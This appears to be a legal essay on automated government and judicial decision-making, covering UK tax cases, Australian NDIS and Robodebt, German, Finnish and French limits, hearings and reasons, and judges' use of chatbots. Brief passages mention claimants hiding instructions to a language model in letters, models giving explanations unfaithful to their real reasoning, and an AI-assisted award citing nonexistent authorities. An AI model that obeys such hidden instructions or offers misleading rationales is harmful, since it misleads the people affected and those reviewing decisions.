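Unlike Pintarich, British taxpayers have argued that a computer's output had no legal effect, because a statute required an officer to act.

In *Khan Properties* (2017), the First-tier Tribunal, where tax appeals begin, held that a company's penalty for filing its tax return late was invalid because a computer had imposed it. The statute allowed an authorised officer to set the penalty at an amount that was "in his opinion" correct or appropriate, and Judge Richard Thomas held that this required a "flesh and blood human being". The penalty notice from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, included the words "I attach" but did not name anyone, according to Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017). PwC's *Penalties for late filing of returns* notes that the judge pointed to social security law, which specifically provides for computers.

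HMRC lost again in *Expion* (2018). When asked who had imposed the penalties, HMRC replied that its computers had issued them automatically and that "we cannot provide a named person", according to RPC's *Expion*.

The Upper Tribunal's decision in *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019) was more favourable to HMRC, but it concerned a different power. The law requires "an officer" to give people notice that they must file a return, but the officer need not form an opinion about an amount. According to HMRC's evidence, a team of officers set the criteria for who had to file, and a computer searched the records for people who met them. Officers checked a sample of 200 cases, and a contractor posted the paper notices. The tribunal held that officers had authorised every notice by choosing the criteria, even though none of them had considered Mr Rogers or Mr Shaw.

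This reasoning moves the human decision from the individual case to the design of the rule. It works well when the rule settles the answer, as it does for a late return. It would not have helped Pintarich, because nobody at the tax office had adopted a rule that waived interest for people like him. It is also hard to apply to a trained model, because no officer wrote the model's criteria.

The government had already announced that it would change the law. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 provides that HMRC itself may do anything that tax legislation allows an officer to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Anything HMRC does this way has the same effect as if an officer had done it. Parliament made the section retrospective, but taxpayers who had won on this point before 11 March 2020 generally kept the benefit of those rulings.

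The Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) shows how much difference section 103 made. Marano was challenging penalties of £574,422 for not filing his 2012–13 return on time. HMRC's records showed that its system had issued the notices, but it produced no evidence of who had designed or authorised the process. The Upper Tribunal found the evidence insufficient and would have ruled for Marano under the old law, but it held that section 103 made the notices and penalties valid. The Court of Appeal agreed that HMRC no longer has to prove that an officer was involved.

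Lady Justice Asplin added that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence", but she did not define the term. She also left open whether the section covers a process without any human involvement. Her remark about AI does not bind later courts, because both sides accepted that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves. HMRC would still be taking a risk if it relied on section 103 to let a trained model choose whom to penalise.

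### Statutes that let a computer decide

The social security provision that Judge Thomas probably had in mind is section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998. It allows a computer, as well as an official, to make the Secretary of State's decisions about benefits, provided an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Because the section expressly allows the computer to decide, there is no need to look for a mental process.

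Australian statutes usually authorise automated decisions in two steps. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which Parliament added in 2001, first lets the Secretary, who heads the department, use computer programs for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. It then provides that a decision made by a program is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Lawyers call this second step a deeming provision, because under it courts must treat something as true whether or not it is. Such a provision would meet the majority's objection in *Pintarich*, but neither side in that case relied on one.

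Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 Australian Acts that let computers make decisions, and reported that most of these provisions had passed with little or no debate. Section 6A was a small part of a bill about debt recovery. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances, though it may have counted differently. Some provisions cover only particular decisions, while others extend to steps such as investigations.

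In March 2026 Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, advised departments that a system needs "express legislative authority" to make an administrative decision under legislation. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) is not a statement of official policy and does not bind the courts. But it is a sensible reading of *Pintarich*, since an agency that automates decisions without that authority risks a finding that it made no decision.

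A program that only recommends a result does not need this authority. The Attorney-General's Department puts a program in this category even if an official signs its recommended decision with "no analysis of their own". An agency could therefore avoid asking Parliament for permission by having an official sign each recommendation without reviewing it. The department recognises this problem and suggests that such a system may need the same safeguards as one that makes the final decision.

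A bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which the Senate was considering in August 2026, goes further than section 6A. It would allow automated decisions, with some protections, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). FeedBagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making* quotes wording that extends this to decisions that involve "a state of mind being formed". That phrase matters because many statutes let officials act only if they are satisfied of something. The tax office, for example, could waive Pintarich's interest only if it was satisfied that there were good grounds. Under this wording, a program's output could apparently count as an official's being satisfied, even if no official had thought about the case. (Whether software should make evaluative decisions at all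 is a separate question.)

Australia has no general statute on automated decisions by government. The Attorney-General is leading work on a federal framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would make such a framework compulsory.

### Whether the named official is really responsible

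According to OPC, a provision that authorises automated decisions must nominate, by title, a natural person who has "ultimate responsibility" for them. The nominee is usually the minister or the head of the department. The guidance also allows the nominee to be an organisation with its own legal personality, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a natural person.

Because the law deems the decision to be the Secretary's, the woman whose disability claim was refused has a decision to challenge and an official to bring the challenge against. The Secretary also cannot defend an unlawful result by blaming the program. Section 6A was in force throughout Robodebt but did not make the scheme lawful. A deemed decision must comply with the same rules as any other, and the Secretary had no power to calculate debts by averaging people's incomes.

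In other respects the responsibility can be nominal. The Secretary has almost certainly never heard of the woman or her claim, and will not normally have to pay her anything if her challenge succeeds. Under the *Carltona* principle, a British minister can at least question the official who decided, but a Secretary can get an explanation of a program's result only if someone in the department understands how the program reached it. Without such a person, the deeming provision satisfies the requirement of personal performance only formally.

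The wording of some statutes could give the responsibility more substance. Section 6A covers only programs "under the Secretary's control". Suppose a private developer updates a model without telling the department, and the new version refuses claims that the old one would have granted. A claimant could argue that the program was no longer under the Secretary's control, so its refusals were not the Secretary's decisions. The British social security provision is stronger in one way, because it requires an officer to be responsible for operating the computer, and that officer is more likely than the head of a department to know how it works.

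Section 103 has no such condition. After *Marano*, HMRC has to show only that a notice was its own. That is probably enough for a fixed £100 penalty for a late return, since Parliament has set the amount and the taxpayer can appeal. It would be a weak form of responsibility for a decision that required judgement, because no identifiable person would have to explain the decision. In its submission on the disability bill, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objects that the bill would roll back protections for human oversight and responsibility.

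### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with the reverse problem, in which one organisation formally makes a decision that another organisation's software may already have settled. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

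The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, subject to exceptions and safeguards. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low.

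The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If the law had treated only the lender as making a decision, OQ could not have used her right to information about automated decisions against SCHUFA. The lender would have had to explain the score, but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. This is a strong reason for the ruling, because without it two companies could avoid the law by dividing the work between them.

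On the usual Australian approach, a decision must generally be final, so OQ's score would be only a step towards one. The Court of Justice looked instead at how much the score affected the outcome, which better reflects what happens to the applicant but is harder to apply. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whose scores fall below a certain level, while another also examines their income and refuses 60. The first bank draws strongly on the score, but it is debatable whether the second does. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank and only information when it goes to the second, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it.

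After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. This does not fully answer the court, because a lender can draw strongly on a score without relying on it alone. But a high rate of agreement between scores and lending decisions does not prove that lenders draw strongly on the scores, since a loan officer who examines every file may agree with an accurate score nearly every time.

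The ruling concerns data protection, so it does not determine whether a public body's decision is valid. English courts do not have to follow it because it came after Brexit. If Ms Pike lived in Germany, however, she could argue that the software's figure of 18 hours was the decision about her care. The council would reply that the officer who clicked "approve" made the decision. It could add that SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas the council had both run the software and acted on the result. But if its officers approved almost every figure without considering it, the court's reasoning would favour Ms Pike.

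## Discretion as the limit on automated decisions

A statute can treat a program's output as an official's decision, but that leaves open which decisions officials should delegate to software. Many lawyers and some legislatures exclude decisions that involve *discretion*, which is legal freedom to choose between outcomes on the merits of the individual case. On this view, software may calculate a pension rate but may not decide whether to forgive a debt. In August 2026 Australia passed a law that appears to depart from this view by letting the agency that runs its disability insurance scheme automate discretionary decisions.

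### Rules, judgements and discretion

A claimant with more than £16,000 in savings does not qualify for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Once an official knows how much she has, only one answer is correct. A claimant who misses a jobcentre appointment can lose some of her benefit unless she had a good reason. Deciding whether a child's illness was a good reason takes an *evaluative judgement*, because the official has to apply a loose standard to the facts and sensible officials may disagree. Under the legislation, the department "may" recover money it has overpaid a claimant, so an official has discretion to collect the debt or let it go, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

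The wording of a statute does not always show which of these it requires. Under the Australian disability scheme, for example, the agency's chief executive must be "satisfied" that a claim for payment arrived in time. This can be checked by comparing dates, even though the word "satisfied" suggests a judgement. Deciding whether someone has made "reasonable efforts", one of the examples in OPC's guidance, does require judgement.

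### The gas cylinders in British Oxygen

English judges protect discretion through the rule against *fettering*. An official fetters a discretion by applying a fixed policy to every case without considering exceptions, and this is unlawful even if the policy is sensible.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). An Act allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to give firms grants towards new equipment, but the Board decided not to fund any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders and received no grant for them because each cost about £20.

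British Oxygen lost. Lord Reid said that a department with many applications was bound to develop a policy, perhaps one so precise that it amounted to a rule. It could do so lawfully if it was always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and the Board had listened to the company. Viscount Dilhorne doubted whether even this willingness to listen was necessary, since he saw little point in considering applications that were bound to fail under the policy.

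A public authority that follows a policy must genuinely listen to people who ask for an exception. In *Collymore* (1995), Warwickshire County Council's policy on student grants allowed for exceptions, but hundreds of appeals over three years had produced none. The judge held that the council had applied the policy too rigidly.

A program could therefore lawfully apply the £25 limit, provided that someone with the power to make exceptions read the letters from firms that objected. Sales suggests that the rule against fettering may limit AI to assisting with discretionary decisions, for example by flagging cases for an official to examine closely.

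Software can also fetter a discretion by accident. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) mentions the Targeted Compliance Framework, an Australian system that suspends and cancels jobseekers' payments. A 2022 change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel payments, but the system kept cancelling them as before. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

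### Where Germany, Finland and France draw the line

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, is the clearest example of a limit based on discretion. An authority may fully automate a decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a *margin of assessment*. The second term is narrower than "evaluative judgement" because it covers only the few judgements that German courts largely leave to the authority, such as marking an exam. Courts decide for themselves what most other vague legal terms mean, so the wording of section 35a does not stop a program from applying those terms.

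Germany's separate rules for taxes and social benefits let an authority automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the case, and they do not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts that a person has put forward and the automated process would miss. This duty applies even when the authority has no discretion, because a program can apply the right rule to incomplete facts.

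In Finland, the main concern was who would answer for a mistake. The constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their actions, and they can be prosecuted for a serious breach. In 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the tax authority for automating decisions without a clear legal basis, partly because it was uncertain which official was responsible for each decision. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had raised the same problem about a plan to automate immigration decisions.

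Under rules in force since May 2023, a Finnish authority may automate a case if the case needs no individual consideration or if an official has already given it that consideration. Officials must write the processing rules in advance, and the authority must record who is responsible for them.

In France, the limit depends on whether the authority controls the software. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that let public bodies base decisions about individuals on an algorithm alone. They argued that officials would give up their power to systems that could learn new rules on their own. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council upheld the law because officials would still set the rules and criteria beforehand. The Council also required that the authority be able to explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the algorithm handled her case. An authority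 therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A developer could avoid this ban by freezing a model before release, but the authority would still have to explain the model's results.

### Australia's disability insurance law

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) had 774,456 participants at the end of March 2026 (Parliamentary Library, *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26*, 2026). The government introduced its bill in May, mainly to slow the growth of the scheme's costs. Parliament passed it on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS website, 2026). As introduced, the bill would have brought the automation provisions into force a week after signing.

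Section 59B(4) allows the chief executive to have a computer program take action that involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan, Sacher and Santow of the University of Technology Sydney knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed automated discretion.

Section 59D withdraws much of this. Before a program can make such a decision, the chief executive must issue a *standard operating procedure*, which lists circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a computer to detect. If a case fits none of them, it goes to a human. In an example from the Australian Department of Health, a program could approve a claim for inexpensive equipment if the item cost less than a set amount, was on an approved list and was consistent with the person's plan.

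The chief executive may therefore decide some discretionary cases in advance and use a program to apply those decisions, but the law does not let the program weigh up a case itself. British tax officers did much the same in *Rogers and Shaw* when they chose the criteria for sending out notices.

The government argues mainly from the volume of claims. The agency handles more than 660,000 a day, many already with the help of software, and the department considers it impossible to process them all by hand. The Act itself lists only provisions on grouping supports and paying claims. The minister can add others through an instrument that Parliament can reject, but if they involve discretion or judgement, the minister must first be satisfied that adding them is appropriate. The department left out decisions about people's new plans because it had not yet worked out how automation would operate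 there. Brennan and colleagues reply that the government should come back to Parliament once it has worked this out.

A less obvious problem is that the procedure refers a case to a human only when the case matches nothing on the list. Suppose the Act let the chief executive accept late requests, but under the procedure a late request always failed. A man who missed the deadline because he was in intensive care would match the listed circumstance, so the program would refuse him and no human would see his explanation. Under *British Oxygen*, an official would have had to listen. An Australian court might avoid this result, because the chief executive must also be satisfied that the procedure is consistent with how she could make the decision herself, and the court could take that to require room for exceptions.

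The chief executive can replace a program's decision that was not "correct or preferable", for instance because the program lacked relevant information. She must do this personally, because her powers over automation are the only ones that the Act expressly forbids her to delegate. The duty to act personally therefore applies to supervising the software instead of making individual decisions. Brennan and colleagues object that staff who notice a mistake will not be able to correct it this way, and that nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request. They have a point, since if programs decided all 660,000 daily claims and only one in 100,000 needed correcting, she would have to deal with more than six every day. People still keep any right they already had to a review of the decision.

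A Senate committee published an interim report on the bill in June, and Parliament's human rights committee also made recommendations, according to the *NDIS Reforms Senate Inquiry Supplementary Submission* (2026) from AFDO, a federation of disability organisations. People with Disability Australia's *Supplementary Paper* (2026) proposed banning automated decisions altogether. The government made a smaller concession in response to concerns about transparency, adding a duty to publish each proposed procedure seven days before the chief executive issues it. The final Senate amendments, as summarised in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), improved safeguards for people with debts but did not mention automation.

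The four laws can give different answers to the same proposal. Suppose an agency has a discretion to forgive debts, and its country's law otherwise allows it to automate the decision:

| Law | A program forgives every debt under £50 | A trained model predicts whether an official would forgive the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's section 35a | No, because the decision is discretionary | No, for the same reason |
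| Finland's 2023 rules | Yes, if officials have decided that such debts need no individual consideration | No, because officials did not write the model's rules |
| France's 2018 decision | Yes | Only if the model cannot revise itself unchecked and the agency can explain each result |
| Australia's NDIS law | Yes, if the chief executive has issued a procedure with that outcome | No, because the outcome would not follow from listed circumstances |

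The Australian law is therefore stricter about trained models than its critics imply. It might still let a trained model detect whether a listed circumstance exists, if the chief executive considers the circumstance objective enough.

### The dispute over the aged-care tool

Australia's aged-care assessment tool also fixes outcomes in advance, but for much harder judgements than whether to pay for inexpensive equipment. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament that humans had been "unable to override a result when they believe it to be incorrect".

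This is compatible with the department's position that a human delegate makes the decision, because the delegate can sign a result that the assessor who met the person had instructions not to override.

This is not unlawful fettering if the rules validly prescribe the algorithm, because the delegate then has no discretion to fetter. But if the delegate must still form a view of the person's needs, an instruction to accept the algorithm's answer looks much like the housing minister's mistake in *Lavender*.

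Brennan and colleagues report 834 requests for a review by March 2026 and cite a 50 per cent rise in demand for advocacy services since the tool was introduced. Those figures show that many people were unhappy, but they don't measure how often the tool was wrong. Chaney complains that the government's planned review route covers only results that are "clearly incorrect", so it may not help someone whose assessor thinks the level is probably one too low.

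The disability scheme may soon have a similar dispute over its computer-generated plans. According to Brennan and colleagues, an assessor who disagreed with a plan could only request another assessment with different inputs. That gives assessors an incentive to adjust the answers until the program produces the result they want.

### The argument from discretion

The case for keeping discretion away from software goes roughly as follows:

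1. Legislators give officials discretion so that they can do justice in individual cases, including cases with facts that nobody foresaw.
2. A program applies criteria that people fixed beforehand.
3. A program therefore cannot respond to unforeseen facts.
4. So officials should not leave a discretion to a program.

Sales supports the second premise by pointing out that someone may always have a relevant circumstance that nobody trained the algorithm to handle. This is true of programs with fixed rules and of trained models that accept only a fixed set of inputs. If the form has no box for "my brother died last week", such a model cannot take the death into account, however many past cases its developer trained it on.

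The second premise is now false as a claim about all software. A language model can read the claimant's letter and connect the brother's death with the missed appointment much as an official would, even if nobody foresaw that circumstance. The model's internal settings may stay the same from one case to the next, as an official's training and character do, but that does not limit it to a fixed list of relevant facts.

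Brennan and colleagues make the weaker claim that even sophisticated AI relies on patterns in data and can rarely assess someone's circumstances with nuance. Sales likewise said in November 2025 that AI was "at the moment" poorly suited to judging whether someone is of good character. Both claims are about how well the software performs, so an agency could test them for a particular model and kind of decision, and the results may change with the next model.

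Language models also have problems that fixed rules do not. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, so two claimants with the same story may get different results because one of them writes better. A claimant could also hide an instruction to the model in her letter. A moving letter can sway an official too, but if one model reads every letter, a phrase that works once could work thousands of times before anyone notices. An agency that chooses a language model for its ability to respond to individuals therefore loses some of the consistency that made automation attractive.

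The Finnish reason for limiting automated discretion is better because it does not depend on software remaining bad at judgement. Even if a model responded perfectly to every new fact, no official would have written the rule it applied or be able to answer for it in the usual way.

### The value of consistency

The first premise is correct that discretion helps people with unusual circumstances, but it omits the disadvantages for everyone else. Officials judge cases differently, and they get tired. Sales points out that no official can compare a decision with every earlier one, whereas an automated system can treat like cases alike. He also cites a warning from 1962 that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

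Sometimes a person is better protected by a rule applied consistently than by an official's judgment. In *Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015), a student from India applied to extend his visa and had to show that he had held enough money for 28 days, but his bank statement covered only 22. The Home Office's own instructions told caseworkers to ask for missing statements in such cases, but the caseworker refused the application without asking. The UK Supreme Court held that the student was entitled to have the department follow its policy. A simple program that applied the instruction would have asked him for the missing statements.

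An invented example shows how the two values conflict. Of 1,000 claims, 950 are ordinary and 50 involve a fact the rule-makers did not foresee. A program gets all the ordinary ones right and all the unusual ones wrong. Officials get 90 per cent of the ordinary ones right and 80 per cent of the unusual ones.

| Who decides | Ordinary claims decided correctly | Unusual claims decided correctly | Total |
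|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Officials alone | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Program, with all 50 unusual claims sent to officials | 950 | 40 | 990 |
| Program, with only 30 of the 50 sent to officials | 950 | 24 | 974 |

The program alone makes fewer mistakes than the officials, but all of its mistakes affect people whose circumstances are unusual. According to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), Monique Ryan, another independent MP, has this worry about disability decisions and argues that averages are a poor guide because people's circumstances vary so much.

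Sending unusual claims to officials works best, but someone or something has to recognise them first. Matching claims against a list, as the NDIS law does, will miss people like the man in intensive care. A language model may be more useful for this than for deciding claims, since it could read every letter for facts that the rules do not cover. If it sent an ordinary claim to an official by mistake, the claimant would lose only some time. But it would have to catch nearly all the unusual claims, because nobody would read the ones it did not send on.

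### Robodebt

A limit based on discretion can also lead people to assume wrongly that decisions involving no discretion are safe to automate. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, appeared to involve only arithmetic. To find people who had earned more than they reported while receiving benefits, the government took each recipient's annual income, as employers had reported it to the tax office, divided it by 26, and treated the result as the recipient's earnings in each fortnight.

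Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and received a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. He earned nothing while on the benefit, so he was entitled to all of it. But his annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Based on that average, he should have received A$450 less each fortnight, so he appears to owe A$5,850 for the 13 fortnights.

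The division is correct, but the law did not allow the debt because entitlement depended, with limited exceptions, on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. An annual average cannot show that for anyone whose income varied. The government also shifted the burden of proof by asking people for payslips that could be several years old and using the average if they did not provide them. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid because averaging could not establish that she owed it.

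When Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million of that. Later estimates put the number of people slightly higher, and remedying the injustice cost taxpayers about A$2 billion, according to UTS (2026).

Working out how much somebody earned in a fortnight takes no discretion, so a ban on automating discretion would not have stopped Robodebt. Officials had used their judgement earlier, when they decided that an annual figure was good enough evidence of fortnightly earnings. They decided this once, for everyone, and the program then applied it as if it were part of the calculation. An official who looked at the file of the man in the example might have noticed that the man had no job in the months when he received the benefit.

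Publishing the formula before using it would have been a better safeguard, because anyone who knew the fortnightly rule could have spotted the error. The NDIS law requires this only for decisions that involve discretion, judgement or a state of mind. For purely arithmetical steps, the chief executive need only announce which provisions she has automated. She must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what she could lawfully do herself, but failing to do so does not in itself invalidate a decision, so a person with an unlawful debt would still have to show what was wrong with the calculation.

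## What a hearing and reasons require of the one who decides

A published formula lets people check a scheme like Robodebt, which treated everyone alike. When a decision depends on a person's own circumstances, she also needs a chance to explain them to whoever decides, and an explanation of the result. Courts developed these requirements of a hearing and reasons for human officials, but some of what they protect doesn't depend on the official being human.

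### The Secretary and the stockyards

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that firms could charge for trading livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the evidence and an Acting Secretary listened to the lawyers, but the Secretary signed the order. The firms alleged that he had not heard or read any of the evidence or argument, and knew only what his staff had told him in private. A lower court struck out the allegation. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the U.S. Supreme Court restored the allegation.

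Hughes distinguished this from delegation. If the official who heard the argument had also made the order, the only issue would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the decision to him. The alleged fault was that one man had heard the case and another had decided it. Staff could gather and analyse the evidence, and the Secretary could read the arguments instead of listening to them. But he had to weigh the evidence himself, because the courts treated his findings of fact as conclusive on the assumption that he had done so.

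The rule therefore requires whoever decides to also hear the evidence. An official who signs a program's recommendation without looking at the claimant's evidence breaks the rule, even if the program has analysed every page. If a statute let the program decide, the decider would at least have received the evidence. It is less clear whether that would count as hearing, since Hughes described someone "bound in good conscience" to consider the evidence.

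Back in the lower court, the firms questioned the Secretary. He had looked through parts of the record of more than 11,000 pages, read the firms' briefs and the transcript of the argument, and discussed the proposed findings with his officials. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court held the order void for a different reason, that the firms had never had a fair chance to learn the government's case and answer it.

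The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court for the fourth time in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). Justice Frankfurter said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he studied the record or consulted his staff, just as nobody could question a judge about such things. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allowed such questions if there was strong evidence of bad faith or if the official had made no formal findings.

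This makes the 1936 rule hard to enforce. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day can state in each that she considered the evidence, and the person affected can seldom ask her whether she did. Computer logs may help, because they can show whether she opened the file and for how long, without anyone asking what she thought. The average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors allegedly spent on each case is this kind of evidence. A court might still regard a demand for logs as prying, but checking logs intrudes much less than cross-examining a cabinet member.

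### Reasons given before and after

The leading English case on reasons is the House of Lords decision in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993). Four men were serving mandatory life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary took confidential advice from judges and then fixed the minimum term each man had to serve as punishment. The men could roughly work out their terms from the dates of their first parole reviews, but nobody would tell them why one had 11 years and another 15.

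Lord Mustill accepted that English law has no general duty to give reasons, but held that fairness required them here. He also held that the men were entitled to know the substance of the judges' advice beforehand. Otherwise a prisoner might be unable to answer a mistaken fact, and would have almost no means of finding an error that would let a court intervene. A murderer never met the Home Secretary and could not tell how his mind was working. Lord Mustill described this position with the words "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that," and thought it unfair to deny these men an explanation that every other prisoner received.

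The oracle in that sentence was an elected politician. Although a human decided their cases, the prisoners got no conversation or explanation. A program that disclosed the evidence and explained the term would have addressed more of their complaints than he did.

Giving reasons can also change the decision. In a case about an arbitrator, discussed below, the Quebec Superior Court (2026) quoted an earlier remark that people with a judicial function often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. Reasons written after the decision is final don't have this benefit.

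English judges also distrust late reasons because, as Sales explains, even an honest official may rationalise a decision in response to a challenge. An official who had to give reasons at the time therefore cannot ordinarily change or add to them later. Courts have been more flexible where the official gave none at first, and Sales would allow some of this flexibility for automated systems, since producing reasons immediately may slow them down. He wants judges to take particular care when the official responsible cannot explain the result.

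A language model can write a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern.

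People do something similar. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They gave reasons such as quality, and none mentioned position. A model has one advantage over a Home Secretary, which is that an expert can change a single fact in the claimant's file and run the model again to see whether the result changes. A human official, however, can stand by a stated reason, and colleagues and courts can hold her to it in the next case.

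### Accuracy, standing and answerability

Hearings and reasons make decisions more accurate, and for that purpose it does not matter who listens. A program that reads all 11,000 pages is better placed to find the facts than a Secretary who reads only parts of them, provided the program understands what it reads.

Giving a person a hearing and reasons also recognises that she has a say in her own case. Much of this is procedural. She can put her case, learn what counts against her, and receive a reply that deals with what she said. A language model could do all of that, but it could not give her the experience of being listened to by another person.

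Finally, giving reasons marks a decision as someone's responsibility. Only people can apologise, resign or face discipline, so only a person can be answerable for it. That person need not decide every case, provided that she or her staff can explain the system's results.

### A judge with a risk score

A judgeship is the clearest example of a personal office. Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's record and answers to questions. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

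The developer treated the weights in the formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy, and that it described people like him rather than him as an individual. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments, saying that he could check the information that went into the program and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The reports must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies suggest the program may wrongly rate more minority offenders as high risk.

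These limits are less strict than they sound. A judge may still use the score, with other factors, to assess whether an offender can safely live in the community, which is very close to deciding whether to imprison him. Independent reasons also have the weakness of any reasons given late, since a judge who has already seen "high risk" can nearly always find something in a criminal record to support it. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked.

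### Judges and arbitrators who consult a chatbot

A language model can supply the reasons for a decision as well as a score. Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of one in judgment T-323 of 2024. A mother wanted her autistic son's health insurer to waive charges for his therapy. A judge in Cartagena ruled for the boy in January 2023, and his judgment included several questions he had put to ChatGPT, such as whether an autistic child is exempt from such charges, along with its answers. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision and justified it from the law before he consulted ChatGPT. The court added that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, that judges must disclose and check what they take from it, and that the body that runs the courts should write guidelines.

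In the United States, the courts have not yet answered the equivalent question about arbitrators, private judges chosen by agreement between the two sides in a dispute. LaPaglia, a customer of Valve, which runs the video game shop Steam, lost an arbitration against the company. He asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces both sides' arguments. LaPaglia pointed to statements in the award that nobody had made at the hearing, such as a remark about horror content on the children's platform Roblox. His lawyer's clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written that paragraph, and it answered that this seemed likely. Valve replied that this was the only evidence about a 27-page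 award, and that LaPaglia's own petition attributed to an 1853 case a quotation that did not appear in it.

On 9 December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition because it did not show that the dispute involved more than $75,000, as federal courts require in such cases. She did not rule on the use of AI. ChatGPT's answer was poor evidence, since chatbots cannot reliably recognise machine-written text. LaPaglia had a stronger complaint about the unsupported facts, which did not depend on who wrote the paragraph. In *Morgan*, the Supreme Court had already said of official hearings that "Nothing can be treated as evidence which is not introduced as such." Someone who loses because of a fact he had no chance to answer has not had a proper hearing, whether the fact came from a chatbot or an arbitrator.

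A Canadian court did address delegation to AI in April 2026. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a residential care provider claimed C$1,225,000 from a Quebec health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline, but every legal authority he relied on for his own reasoning did not exist. Justice Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI, set aside the award and told the parties to choose another arbitrator.

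The judge gave several grounds for the rule against delegation. The parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten and could expect him to decide. Writing the reasons was part of deciding, and an arbitrator must also keep his deliberations secret from third parties. Research assistants and clerks may help, as they could under *Morgan*, if the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons.

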